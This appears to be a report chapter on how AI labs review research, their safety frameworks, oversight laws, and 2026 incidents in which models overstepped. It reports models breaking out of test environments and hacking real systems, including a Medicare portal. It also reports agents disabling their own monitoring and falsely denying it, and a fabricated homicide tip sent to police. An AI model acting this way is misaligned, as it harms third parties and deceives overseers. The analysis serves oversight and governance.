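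Dean's complaint about timing was accurate but incomplete. According to Vice, someone at Google approved the paper the day after Gebru submitted it for review on 7 October. Managers did not order the retraction until about six weeks later. Vice also cited a letter in which Google staff reported that 41% of approvals came after the deadline. If that figure was right, the managers enforced a rule against Gebru that they let many others break.

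His complaint about quality is harder to accept as the main reason. Missing citations are easy to add, and Bender said she was very open to suggestions about the paper's 128 references. The conference's referees would also have reviewed the paper. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, wrote that reviewers had always checked his own submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". If Google's managers cared mostly about the references, they had no obvious reason to refuse when Gebru asked what she could change.

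The most likely motive is therefore reputation, perhaps combined with concern for an important product. The confidential document might show otherwise, and Reuters could not establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review. That uncertainty was itself damaging, because a company that keeps its reasons secret will find it hard to persuade its researchers that those reasons are good. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a letter of protest, and Mitchell spoke of "a serious problem of censorship".

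Google changed its procedures. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing". Executives promised a questionnaire before July to sort projects by risk, and said that most papers would need no extra vetting. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) reports that after "a prominent researcher left", the company revised its research review to make it more consistent and transparent. It gives no details of the new rules, so an outsider can't tell whether an author in Gebru's position would now learn who had objected. The same document reports that a council of senior executives considered large language models that year. They let research continue "cautiously" but ruled out launching any such model without a full review, so they evidently took some of the risks seriously in private.

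### DeepMind's six-month embargo

By 2025 the complaints at Google were mostly about competition. In April the Financial Times reported, after interviewing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes the main change, a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing.

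One researcher could not imagine Google releasing "the transformer papers" now. Google's scientists published the transformer, a design for language models, in 2017, and OpenAI built its GPT models on it. An executive would understandably not want to repeat that. Withholding research also hurts the scientists. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* recounts that one told a newspaper that being unable to publish was a "career killer".

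The embargo's fixed six-month length shows that it was commercial. A dangerous technique is just as dangerous after six months unless someone has used the time to develop a defence, whereas competitors can profit less from a new idea as the field moves on. To tell a commercial delay from a safety one, a researcher can ask whether it ends on a set date or when someone has fixed a problem. A known date is still much better for the author than an open-ended refusal, and six months is short beside the 18 years for which IBM kept its code-breaking method secret.

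Some papers apparently never came out. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that the company held back work in which Google's models did worse than others, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. According to ITdaily, managers held back the second kind because they did not want to appear hostile to a rival, even though publishing it might have helped Google compete. A concern for reputation could therefore stop a paper whichever company it embarrassed, to the detriment of people who use either company's models.

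According to Berkowitz in *Shifting Tides*, DeepMind defended the policy by saying that it gave researchers early clarity about what they could publish, and that the company still published hundreds of papers a year. Early clarity is valuable because a scientist who knows at the start that a project will stay secret can choose another. The number of papers is less reassuring, because a laboratory could publish hundreds of harmless papers and still withhold the few that matter most to the public.

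More recently, the company has also changed what its scientists work on. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy. PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team* says that most of the scientists who wrote the original papers on AlphaFold, the protein-structure program that won its creators a Nobel Prize, had moved to other work within the past year. Unlike an embargo, reassignment takes away some of a scientist's strategic autonomy.

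### Microsoft and the screening of DNA orders

Companies that make DNA to order screen orders to prevent people from buying the genes for dangerous toxins. In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann examined whether AI protein-design tools could produce altered versions of such toxins that the screening would miss. Nearly all of their test sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

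Horvitz brought the work to a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington that October. Greg McKelvey, then in charge of biosecurity at the US National Security Council, approached him with the paper in hand and told him that he probably didn't want to distribute it. This was good advice, but it came partly by luck and after the researchers had written up their results. It also came from a government official at a workshop rather than from a reviewer at Microsoft. If McKelvey had not attended, they might have circulated the paper more widely.

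The researchers then kept the details confidential while they worked with the people who could close the gap. Horvitz's *The Paraphrase Project* lists the first study as a Microsoft technical report dated 27 October 2023. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier paper on the repair, describes work by several organisations across different sectors. They updated the screening software and put the new versions into use. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) published the full study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, in Science only after this, on 2 October 2025, with controlled access to the data.

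In a second trial, the updated tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, Donlon reported for an engineering website. The sequences were computer predictions, so it is unclear how well the proteins would have worked. The researchers published even though the tools still missed some sequences. This seems reasonable, because waiting for perfect screening might have meant never publishing, and other groups needed to know about the problem to work on it. Controlled access helps reduce the remaining risk, because readers can learn that the gap existed without receiving sequences to try on a supplier with old software. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre was glad that someone had recognised the problem early, but expected it to be much harder to predict which new proteins might be dangerous.

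This delay lasted nearly two years, far longer than DeepMind's embargo, but its purpose was clear enough that any of the authors could have explained it. They knew what would make publication acceptable, could see the work progressing, and eventually published the paper in a leading journal.

Still, the case was easier for Microsoft than most. The weakness was in other organisations' screening, so the company had no product to protect and could expect praise for finding it. The lead scientist was also one of Microsoft's most senior executives. A junior researcher who found a similar weakness in Microsoft's own software might have a much harder time, and the protein study can't show how the company would treat her.

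### Publishing disputes at OpenAI

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, and by 2024 he was advising its executives and board on how ready the company and the world were for much more capable AI. He cited limits on publishing as one of his reasons for leaving that year in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its publications from different angles, that he found it hard to write about everything he thought important. He considered some limits reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policy, but for him "the constraints have become too much".

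He is a credible witness because he knew the policy from the inside and was otherwise friendly to the company. He recommended working there to most people, though he thought policy research was more likely than safety work to go better elsewhere. He also left because he wanted more independence and felt he had done much of what he came to do, and he could not say which reason mattered most. OpenAI did not respond to Business Insider's request for comment.

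Brundage named no paper that OpenAI had stopped, so the motive is uncertain. But his account suggests that the company was concerned about its reputation, because he said publishing became harder as it became better known. If safety had been the main concern, the limits would probably have depended on the subject and been light for someone who wrote mainly about regulation and economics.

When he left, the company's economic researchers moved from his team to its new chief economist, Ronnie Chatterji. A year later, four people told Wired that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two of the economic researchers had left partly as a result. One was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* reports that his farewell message described a tension between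 serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". He had helped write OpenAI's research on how people use ChatGPT, according to *Tom Cunningham*, his staff page at METR, the AI testing organisation he later joined.

Soon after Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent staff a memo. Briefly's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* says he wanted the company to "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". He also thought OpenAI should take responsibility for how things turned out, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*. OpenAI replied publicly that it had hired a chief economist and widened the team's work to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society.

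Kwon had a point, because a company that helps cause unemployment ought to do more than measure it. But people outside OpenAI may have solutions too, and they can't propose any for a problem they haven't heard about. The company's reply also doesn't address the complaint, because a team can study a wider range of subjects and still find it hard to publish bad news about one of them.

The evidence about OpenAI's handling of its economic research is thinner than in Gebru's case, since most of it comes from anonymous sources and a leaked message. If those sources are right, safety had little to do with it. Nobody can use an estimate of job losses as a weapon, but it could lead to stricter laws or put off customers. A researcher on the team could look for the motive by comparing how reviewers treat favorable and unfavorable findings. If a study that finds higher wages is released in a week, and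 one with the same methods that finds fewer jobs waits for months, the reviewers are protecting the company. OpenAI could make that comparison possible by announcing its economic studies before anyone knows the results.

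## OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind: who decides on dangerous work

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish little about how they review papers, but each has a public safety framework for dangerous models. At OpenAI and Anthropic, top executives make the final decision. All three decide what needs review mainly by what a model can do. None appears to have published a list of experiments that need approval before they start, as NIH has for genetic engineering.

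### Capabilities that trigger a review

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous ability: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and improving AI itself. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI must have safeguards before it releases a High model. A Critical model also needs them during development, since it might do damage before release.

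OpenAI first applied the Critical label to Astra, the model whose development it restricted in August 2026. On 7 August, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. By 1 September it had firmer evidence. According to *Path to Astra*, the model could, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI was sensible to act before then, because safeguards during development are of little use if the company waits for proof before applying them.

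Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four thresholds. One covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that could replace the few experts able to develop new kinds of these weapons. The third covers AI systems with enough access and independence to carry out serious sabotage, most likely inside AI companies at first. The fourth covers AI that takes over research or dramatically speeds it up.

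According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy to separate the plans it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from recommendations for the whole industry, which it will not promise to follow alone. It reasoned that if careful developers paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. This argument has some force against a long pause in training, but it is a much weaker reason to skip precautions for a single experiment, because keeping one model on an isolated machine barely slows a company down.

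Google DeepMind published the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025 and may have changed some details since. The framework sets "critical capability levels" in areas such as weapons, hacking, manipulation and AI research. Before the company releases a model that has reached one of these levels, staff must write a safety case, a structured argument that they have reduced the risk to an acceptable level.

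| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version | April 2025, with a rewrite under way by August 2026 | July 2026 | September 2025 |
| What triggers review | A model reaches the High or Critical level | A report is due every three to six months, or a model is significantly more capable or risky than earlier ones | A model reaches a critical capability level |
| Who advises | Safety Advisory Group | In-house experts, other staff and sometimes outside reviewers | Staff who prepare the safety case |
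| Who decides | Company leadership, overseen by a board committee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, in some cases with the board and a trust | A governance body that the framework does not name |
| Appeal for a researcher whose project is refused | None in the framework | None in the policy | None in the framework |
| How staff report a breach | Through a separate policy on raising concerns | To the officer, another executive or, if the report concerns the officer, a director | No channel in the framework |

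### Who can refuse

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff, reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, can accept or reject its advice. The group can't hold back a model by itself, so the person who decides on safety also has to consider sales and competitors.

At Anthropic, in-house experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will develop or release. The officer, a member of staff, also interprets the Responsible Scaling Policy, checks that major contracts are consistent with it and receives reports of breaches. If the chief executive and the officer must both approve a project, they will block more harmful projects than if one approval were enough, but also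 more harmless ones. The policy has no procedure for a disagreement between them. It also doesn't protect the officer from being dismissed, as Wilhelm Hueper was at DuPont.

Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help to choose the directors, normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. Both must approve in advance if the decision relies heavily on what the company calls marginal risk, the argument that releasing a model it believes is dangerous would add little danger because competitors already offer something similar. This argument deserves an extra check because every company can make it at once. Three companies could each release a dangerous model on the grounds that the other two were about to do the same. However, the executives will usually be the first to judge whether the argument plays a "major role" in their decision, which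 weakens the check.

None of these procedures gives a researcher a way to challenge a refusal. A researcher can presumably complain to a manager, but outsiders can't tell whether anyone would have to answer. At Anthropic, it's easier to report that the company has been too lax than to challenge a refusal. Staff can report anonymously, and the company promises to investigate, protect them from retaliation and update the board every quarter. A new version of its reporting rules, published in March 2026, also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a breach (Anthropic, 2026).

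### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

A company that sets its own threshold must also judge when it has reached it. Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met in either of two situations. In the first, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. In the second, AI progress is twice as fast as before, automation is plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seems likely to bring even faster progress.

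Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. Suppose the computing power used for training normally triples each year, and better algorithms make it three times as effective. The effective scale of training then grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 a year. At double the pace, it would grow by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81 a year. Making every researcher twice as productive would not necessarily double the pace, because progress also depends on things like computing power for experiments.

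In July 2026 Anthropic decided not to count its threshold as reached when progress is steady or slowing. Suppose a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools made up the whole loss. Progress would be twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the company would not count the threshold as reached. Anthropic reasoned that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. That makes sense if the threshold is meant to warn of runaway growth, but it also means the company could depend heavily on AI for its research without reaching the threshold.

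In February 2026, Anthropic decided that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not reached an earlier version of the threshold, but admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like.

METR, the AI testing organisation, checked Anthropic's reasoning in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026). It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

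Five days later, according to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, basing this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The day before, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's review may have influenced the decision, but an earlier version of the same filing had already warned that Anthropic might reach the threshold imminently.

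Reaching the threshold does not automatically stop any research. Anthropic must get an outside review if it heavily redacts a Risk Report on a model that reaches it, and it plans tighter security and closer monitoring of its own staff and systems. It has promised to delay development only in certain situations. One is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model and it can't yet make a strong argument that its own is safe. Its executives can also choose to pause at other times.

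### Internal deployment and training runs

A company that reviews models only before release can miss what they do inside the company. Anthropic's Risk Reports therefore cover some models that the public can't use. At a minimum, they include any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. If Anthropic concludes between one report and the next that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from sabotage or automated research than earlier models did, it has 30 days to publish an analysis.

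Staff may have been using the model for weeks by the time that analysis appears. Anthropic does have an earlier check, a review before internal deployment, which its *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers. The policy also requires later Risk Reports to explain how the company made such decisions and whether they still look reasonable. This gives the people who approve internal use a reason to keep good records, but it can't undo anything the model did in the meantime.

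OpenAI's 2025 framework also deals with models that might act against the company's wishes during internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post, welcomed this as a big improvement on the previous version but considered the proposed safeguards inadequate. The post also argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment, because OpenAI had not specified how sure it must be that the safeguards work. Google DeepMind extended its safety cases to large-scale internal deployments in 2025, but only for models that reach its advanced levels for AI research.

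Large training runs are becoming a separate trigger for safety review. OpenAI began rewriting its framework after it paused training on some models in the summer of 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), which put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, like those for aircraft and nuclear plants, although OpenAI acknowledged that AI models would be harder to analyse as rigorously.

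OpenAI was still working on rules to formalize these ideas, and apparently had not published a new framework by early December. The proposal would suit tiered review well. A company runs thousands of small experiments but few frontier training runs, and each frontier run uses so much computing power that nobody could easily hide it. A 50-page document would add little to the cost of such a run, but would be far too much for a test that takes an afternoon.

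### Which experiments need approval?

The frameworks are much less helpful to a researcher who wants to know whether she may start an experiment. For example, the researcher who plans to train a small model with a hidden backdoor is probably working with a model too weak to reach any of the companies' thresholds, so the frameworks would not require her to ask anyone. This seems reasonable for a small model on an isolated machine, and NIH treats bacteria that glow green in much the same way.

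Suppose a researcher wants to train the company's most capable model to stop refusing requests for help with hacking, so that she can measure the worst it could do. The company has already reviewed that model with its safeguards working, but her copy would lack some of them. A biologist who proposed the equivalent, such as making a dangerous microbe resistant to an important drug, could check NIH's list to learn who had to approve the experiment. The AI researcher has no such public list. The companies may well have internal rules, some of them possibly strict, but outsiders can't check whether those rules exist or whether anyone follows them.

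Anthropic comes closest to addressing her case in its recommendations for the industry. It says that at the threshold for automated research, a developer should have an internal usage policy and controls that stop employees, including the chief executive, from getting around it. It specifically mentions both internal tools that have fewer restrictions than public products and unauthorised changes to models. But Anthropic will not promise to follow these recommendations unilaterally. Competition is a poor excuse for this, because a company can require a second signature for a dangerous experiment whatever its rivals do.

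Anthropic does aim to monitor the work with an "eyes on everything" system that would collect records of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, worrying behaviour by people or models, and training data that conflicts with the published principles for its models. The search for conflicting training data should detect a deliberately planted backdoor, so the researcher would be wise to tell the monitoring team before she started, even if no rule required it.

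Monitoring of this kind lets researchers start work without prior approval, and it can catch experiments that nobody thought to list. It might have revealed Hendrik Schön's missing records at Bell Labs. But it also lets the company inspect everything its researchers do, which some may resent more than filling out an occasional form. It also comes too late to stop an experiment that could do harm within an hour.

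Access to the model is another possible checkpoint. In 2024 Anthropic described plans for tools that would let researchers work without direct access to a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. Anyone who needed direct access would have to justify it and get another employee's approval, and the access would be temporary. Anthropic designed this to prevent theft, so the approver may ask only whether the researcher can be trusted. The approver could also ask about the experiment, which would take a minute. Researchers would find it hard to go ahead without approval, as they do with radioactive materials at a university.

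### What outside reviewers can see and publish

Companies have recently let outsiders look more closely at their internal work. For its November review, METR received a private version of Anthropic's Risk Report and much other confidential data. Anthropic could remove confidential information from what METR published, and according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

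Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement, which matters a lot here because METR reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could "accelerate other AI developers". Its motive could be safety, because faster competitors might take more risks, or commercial, because they might take customers. Asking what would have to change before publication doesn't separate the two motives in this case, because under either one the company could release the evidence once its rivals already knew what was in it.

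Anthropic's rules for formal outside reviews deal with part of this problem. Reviewers must see nearly the whole Risk Report and comment publicly on whether the redactions were justified. They may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their organisation's income and reputation should not depend entirely on AI companies. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers and can ask for a review itself. These are better protections than Facebook's committee of five employees had. The reviewers assess a finished report, though, so they can criticise a decision but can't stop it.

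Anthropic and OpenAI have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside the companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company had committed to "embedded evaluators" with access like that of employees and had begun working with them. Amodei also wants a law to require them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. They will examine how well OpenAI's models behave and whether its safeguards and monitoring work. OpenAI's arrangements with them cover disputes, conversations with staff, conflicts of interest and the timing of publication.

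An evaluator who works on site could hear about an experiment while it is still being planned, unlike someone who reads a report every few months. Malcolm Beasley valued insiders on the Schön committee for a similar reason. But OpenAI's arrangement is only weeks old, so nobody yet knows what will happen when an evaluator objects to something the company badly wants to do.

### Laws on internal use and whistleblowers

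California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act of 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

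The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Most dangerous research would fall well below that threshold, as nearly all the biology that university committees review presumably does. A company could comply fully with the law without having anyone approve individual experiments.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, the federal government or a suitable person inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous channel, update them monthly on their reports, and pass the reports to directors and senior officers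 at least quarterly. An engineer on a product team who notices that a colleague's backdoored model has reached the company's real software may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law would still protect the engineer, but mainly for reporting violations of the law.

Anthropic's own reporting channel is open to all staff, which is an improvement, but it handles only breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy doesn't list any experiments, so a dangerous one may not breach it. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies to have published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic has since narrowed that gap by publishing its reporting rules.

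Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, developers should also run lighter tests at set points during a model's development. The code lists reminding staff every year about whistleblower protection, and not punishing those who take serious concerns to the authorities, as signs of a healthy attitude to risk. However, the EU's AI Act exempts research and development on a model before it goes on the market, so the European rules constrain purely internal experiments less than products.

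In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. It overlaps with the older Preparedness Framework, but the two may define catastrophic risk differently, so a researcher might reasonably ask which definition applies to her. Only the new framework relies on the laws' thresholds for computing power. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the people who can propose changes include the heads of safety systems and information security and the company's top lawyer.

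TensorFeed, a website about AI, noted that Anthropic had also published a separate document for legal compliance and that Google DeepMind had not. It argued that legal duties are harder to abandon because a voluntary framework "can be edited the night before a launch". Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy is some evidence for this view. The company made the change openly and gave its reasons, but still dropped a promise to pause just as its models were becoming more dangerous.

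### Reorganisations and resignations

Reviewers' standing also depends on where they sit in the company. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models and designed ways to contain them. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the newspaper dated this to the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment. Senior staff in existing teams took over subjects such as biology and hacking, and nobody appeared to have lost their job.

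OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team". It said that research leaders for hacking, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The two sides disagreed about whether what remained was still a team, but Constantin noted that they did not dispute how the work had been divided.

A specialist who works beside the people building a model will probably learn about a risky experiment sooner than someone in a separate department. But objecting is harder if the specialist also depends on those colleagues for promotion or computing power. Having these specialists report to the head of safety should reduce this problem, provided that she controls their pay and careers. OpenAI didn't make clear in its reply whether she does.

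David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken" (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...*). OpenAI answered that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson's account is useful because his job would have let him see how the company turns test results into public assurances. But his complaint about culture doesn't establish that executives had overruled a reviewer or softened a report. OpenAI could cite its pauses that summer as evidence that it does slow down, although they came after things had gone wrong.

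Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that he warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He was judging the companies as a whole, so his warning is weaker evidence about how Anthropic treats its reviewers. The newsletter also reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, while judging current models to be low-risk. Senior staff there can evidently say alarming things in public and keep their jobs. Anthropic has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns.

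Resignations may matter to these companies mostly because they affect hiring. Amodei wrote that many recruits joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He said those companies nearly always became more interested in the practice after a few candidates had done so. He has an obvious interest in this account, but if he is even partly right, strong safety review can attract some of the researchers a lab might fear it would drive away, and a public resignation by the person who wrote the safety reports will deter them.

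## OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026: experiments that reached outside systems

The safety frameworks at OpenAI and Anthropic depend on tests of what a model can do. In 2026, some of those tests and other research runs reached outside systems, including an Australian health statistics portal and a Philadelphia police website. The companies mostly found out weeks or months later, by searching old records. Nobody seems to have intended anything reckless, so the incidents are a fair way to judge whether ordinary internal review can catch a dangerous experiment before it starts.

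### OpenAI and the Medicare portal

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and into the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw. OpenAI then reviewed its earlier training and evaluation runs and found in mid-August that a model had entered a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The model accessed both public and non-public files, according to Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026).

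OpenAI told the Australian government about the intrusion on 10 September, 84 days after it happened and about four weeks after the company discovered it. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which draws on press reports and OpenAI's own account, says the company sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. Services Australia, the agency in charge, checked that inbox once a day. Richard Marles, the acting prime minister, met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in September and said Altman did not mention the breach at the meeting.

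The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, 2026). He considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

OpenAI said it had wanted to finish investigating so it could give the agencies a detailed account. It rightly conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. People who run a breached system can start checking their logs after a one-line warning, without knowing why the model acted as it did. But the government also lost time. Staff read the email on 11 September, told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber-security agency, on 15 September, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare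 breach* (2026) also describes delays in Canberra. A phone call to the right person might have saved most of those 12 days.

OpenAI has published many other cases. In September it released six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). By 16 October the total had reached 19, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). The public therefore typically learned of them several months later.

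On 20 October OpenAI described two recent cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation. The cases are worrying because both companies now rely on monitoring to catch what their planners fail to predict.

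### Anthropic's hacking tests

OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 23 July it began checking 141,006 runs in which its Claude models might have reached the internet, and stopped all hacking tests the same day. By the next day it had found six runs in which a model had broken into the real systems of three organisations. It sent warnings to the organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July. The two organisations it reached had not noticed the break-ins.

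The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a simulated network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic uses them to measure how well a model can hack so it can choose suitable safeguards before release. It ran the models without the usual protections against misuse to measure their full ability. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but it did. Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests, had misunderstood each other about the connection.

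In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 obtained passwords and other credentials and reached a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In all four runs against that organisation, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the target was real, but it carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A newer test model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic found this somewhat reassuring, but warned against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases.

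The quick search also missed a fourth intrusion, from January, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records to share with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) attributes the omission partly to the company's wish to disclose quickly. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Publishing early still seems to have been the better choice, because at least two organisations learned of a break-in within days and the public had a corrected count about six weeks later.

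The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, had a similar problem, although no misunderstanding was involved. It deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a capture-the-flag exercise, as was its standard practice at the time. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's rate was far lower, presumably because most of its 141,006 runs had no working connection. AISI published a report on 4 August and has since dropped the practice of enabling internet access.

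### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July Anthropic was running an automated test that had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, "generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages". One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for tips. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip the model submitted, in which it claimed to have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description.

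Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that they said unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators", and that officials met Anthropic's representatives.

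Anthropic disclosed the tip and several other cases on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Other models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data that required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. At about the same time, the White House told AI companies to report security incidents, according to Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

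Anthropic said the cases it had found had "minimal real-world impact". That is a fair description of what happened, but the company was lucky in Philadelphia, because the police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Otherwise, detectives might have spent days looking for a witness who did not exist.

### How long the companies took to notice

| Incident | From event to discovery | From discovery to warning those affected |
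| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | About 8 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| First three organisations (Anthropic) | Up to nearly 4 months | 3 days |
| Fourth organisation (Anthropic) | At least 6 months | Less than 6 weeks |
| Philadelphia police (Anthropic) | 72 days | 9 days |

In every case, most of the delay came before anyone at the company noticed. A rule requiring prompt disclosure, such as the 24-hour limit in NIH's draft policy for reporting a possible laboratory infection, would have shortened only the delay in the last column.

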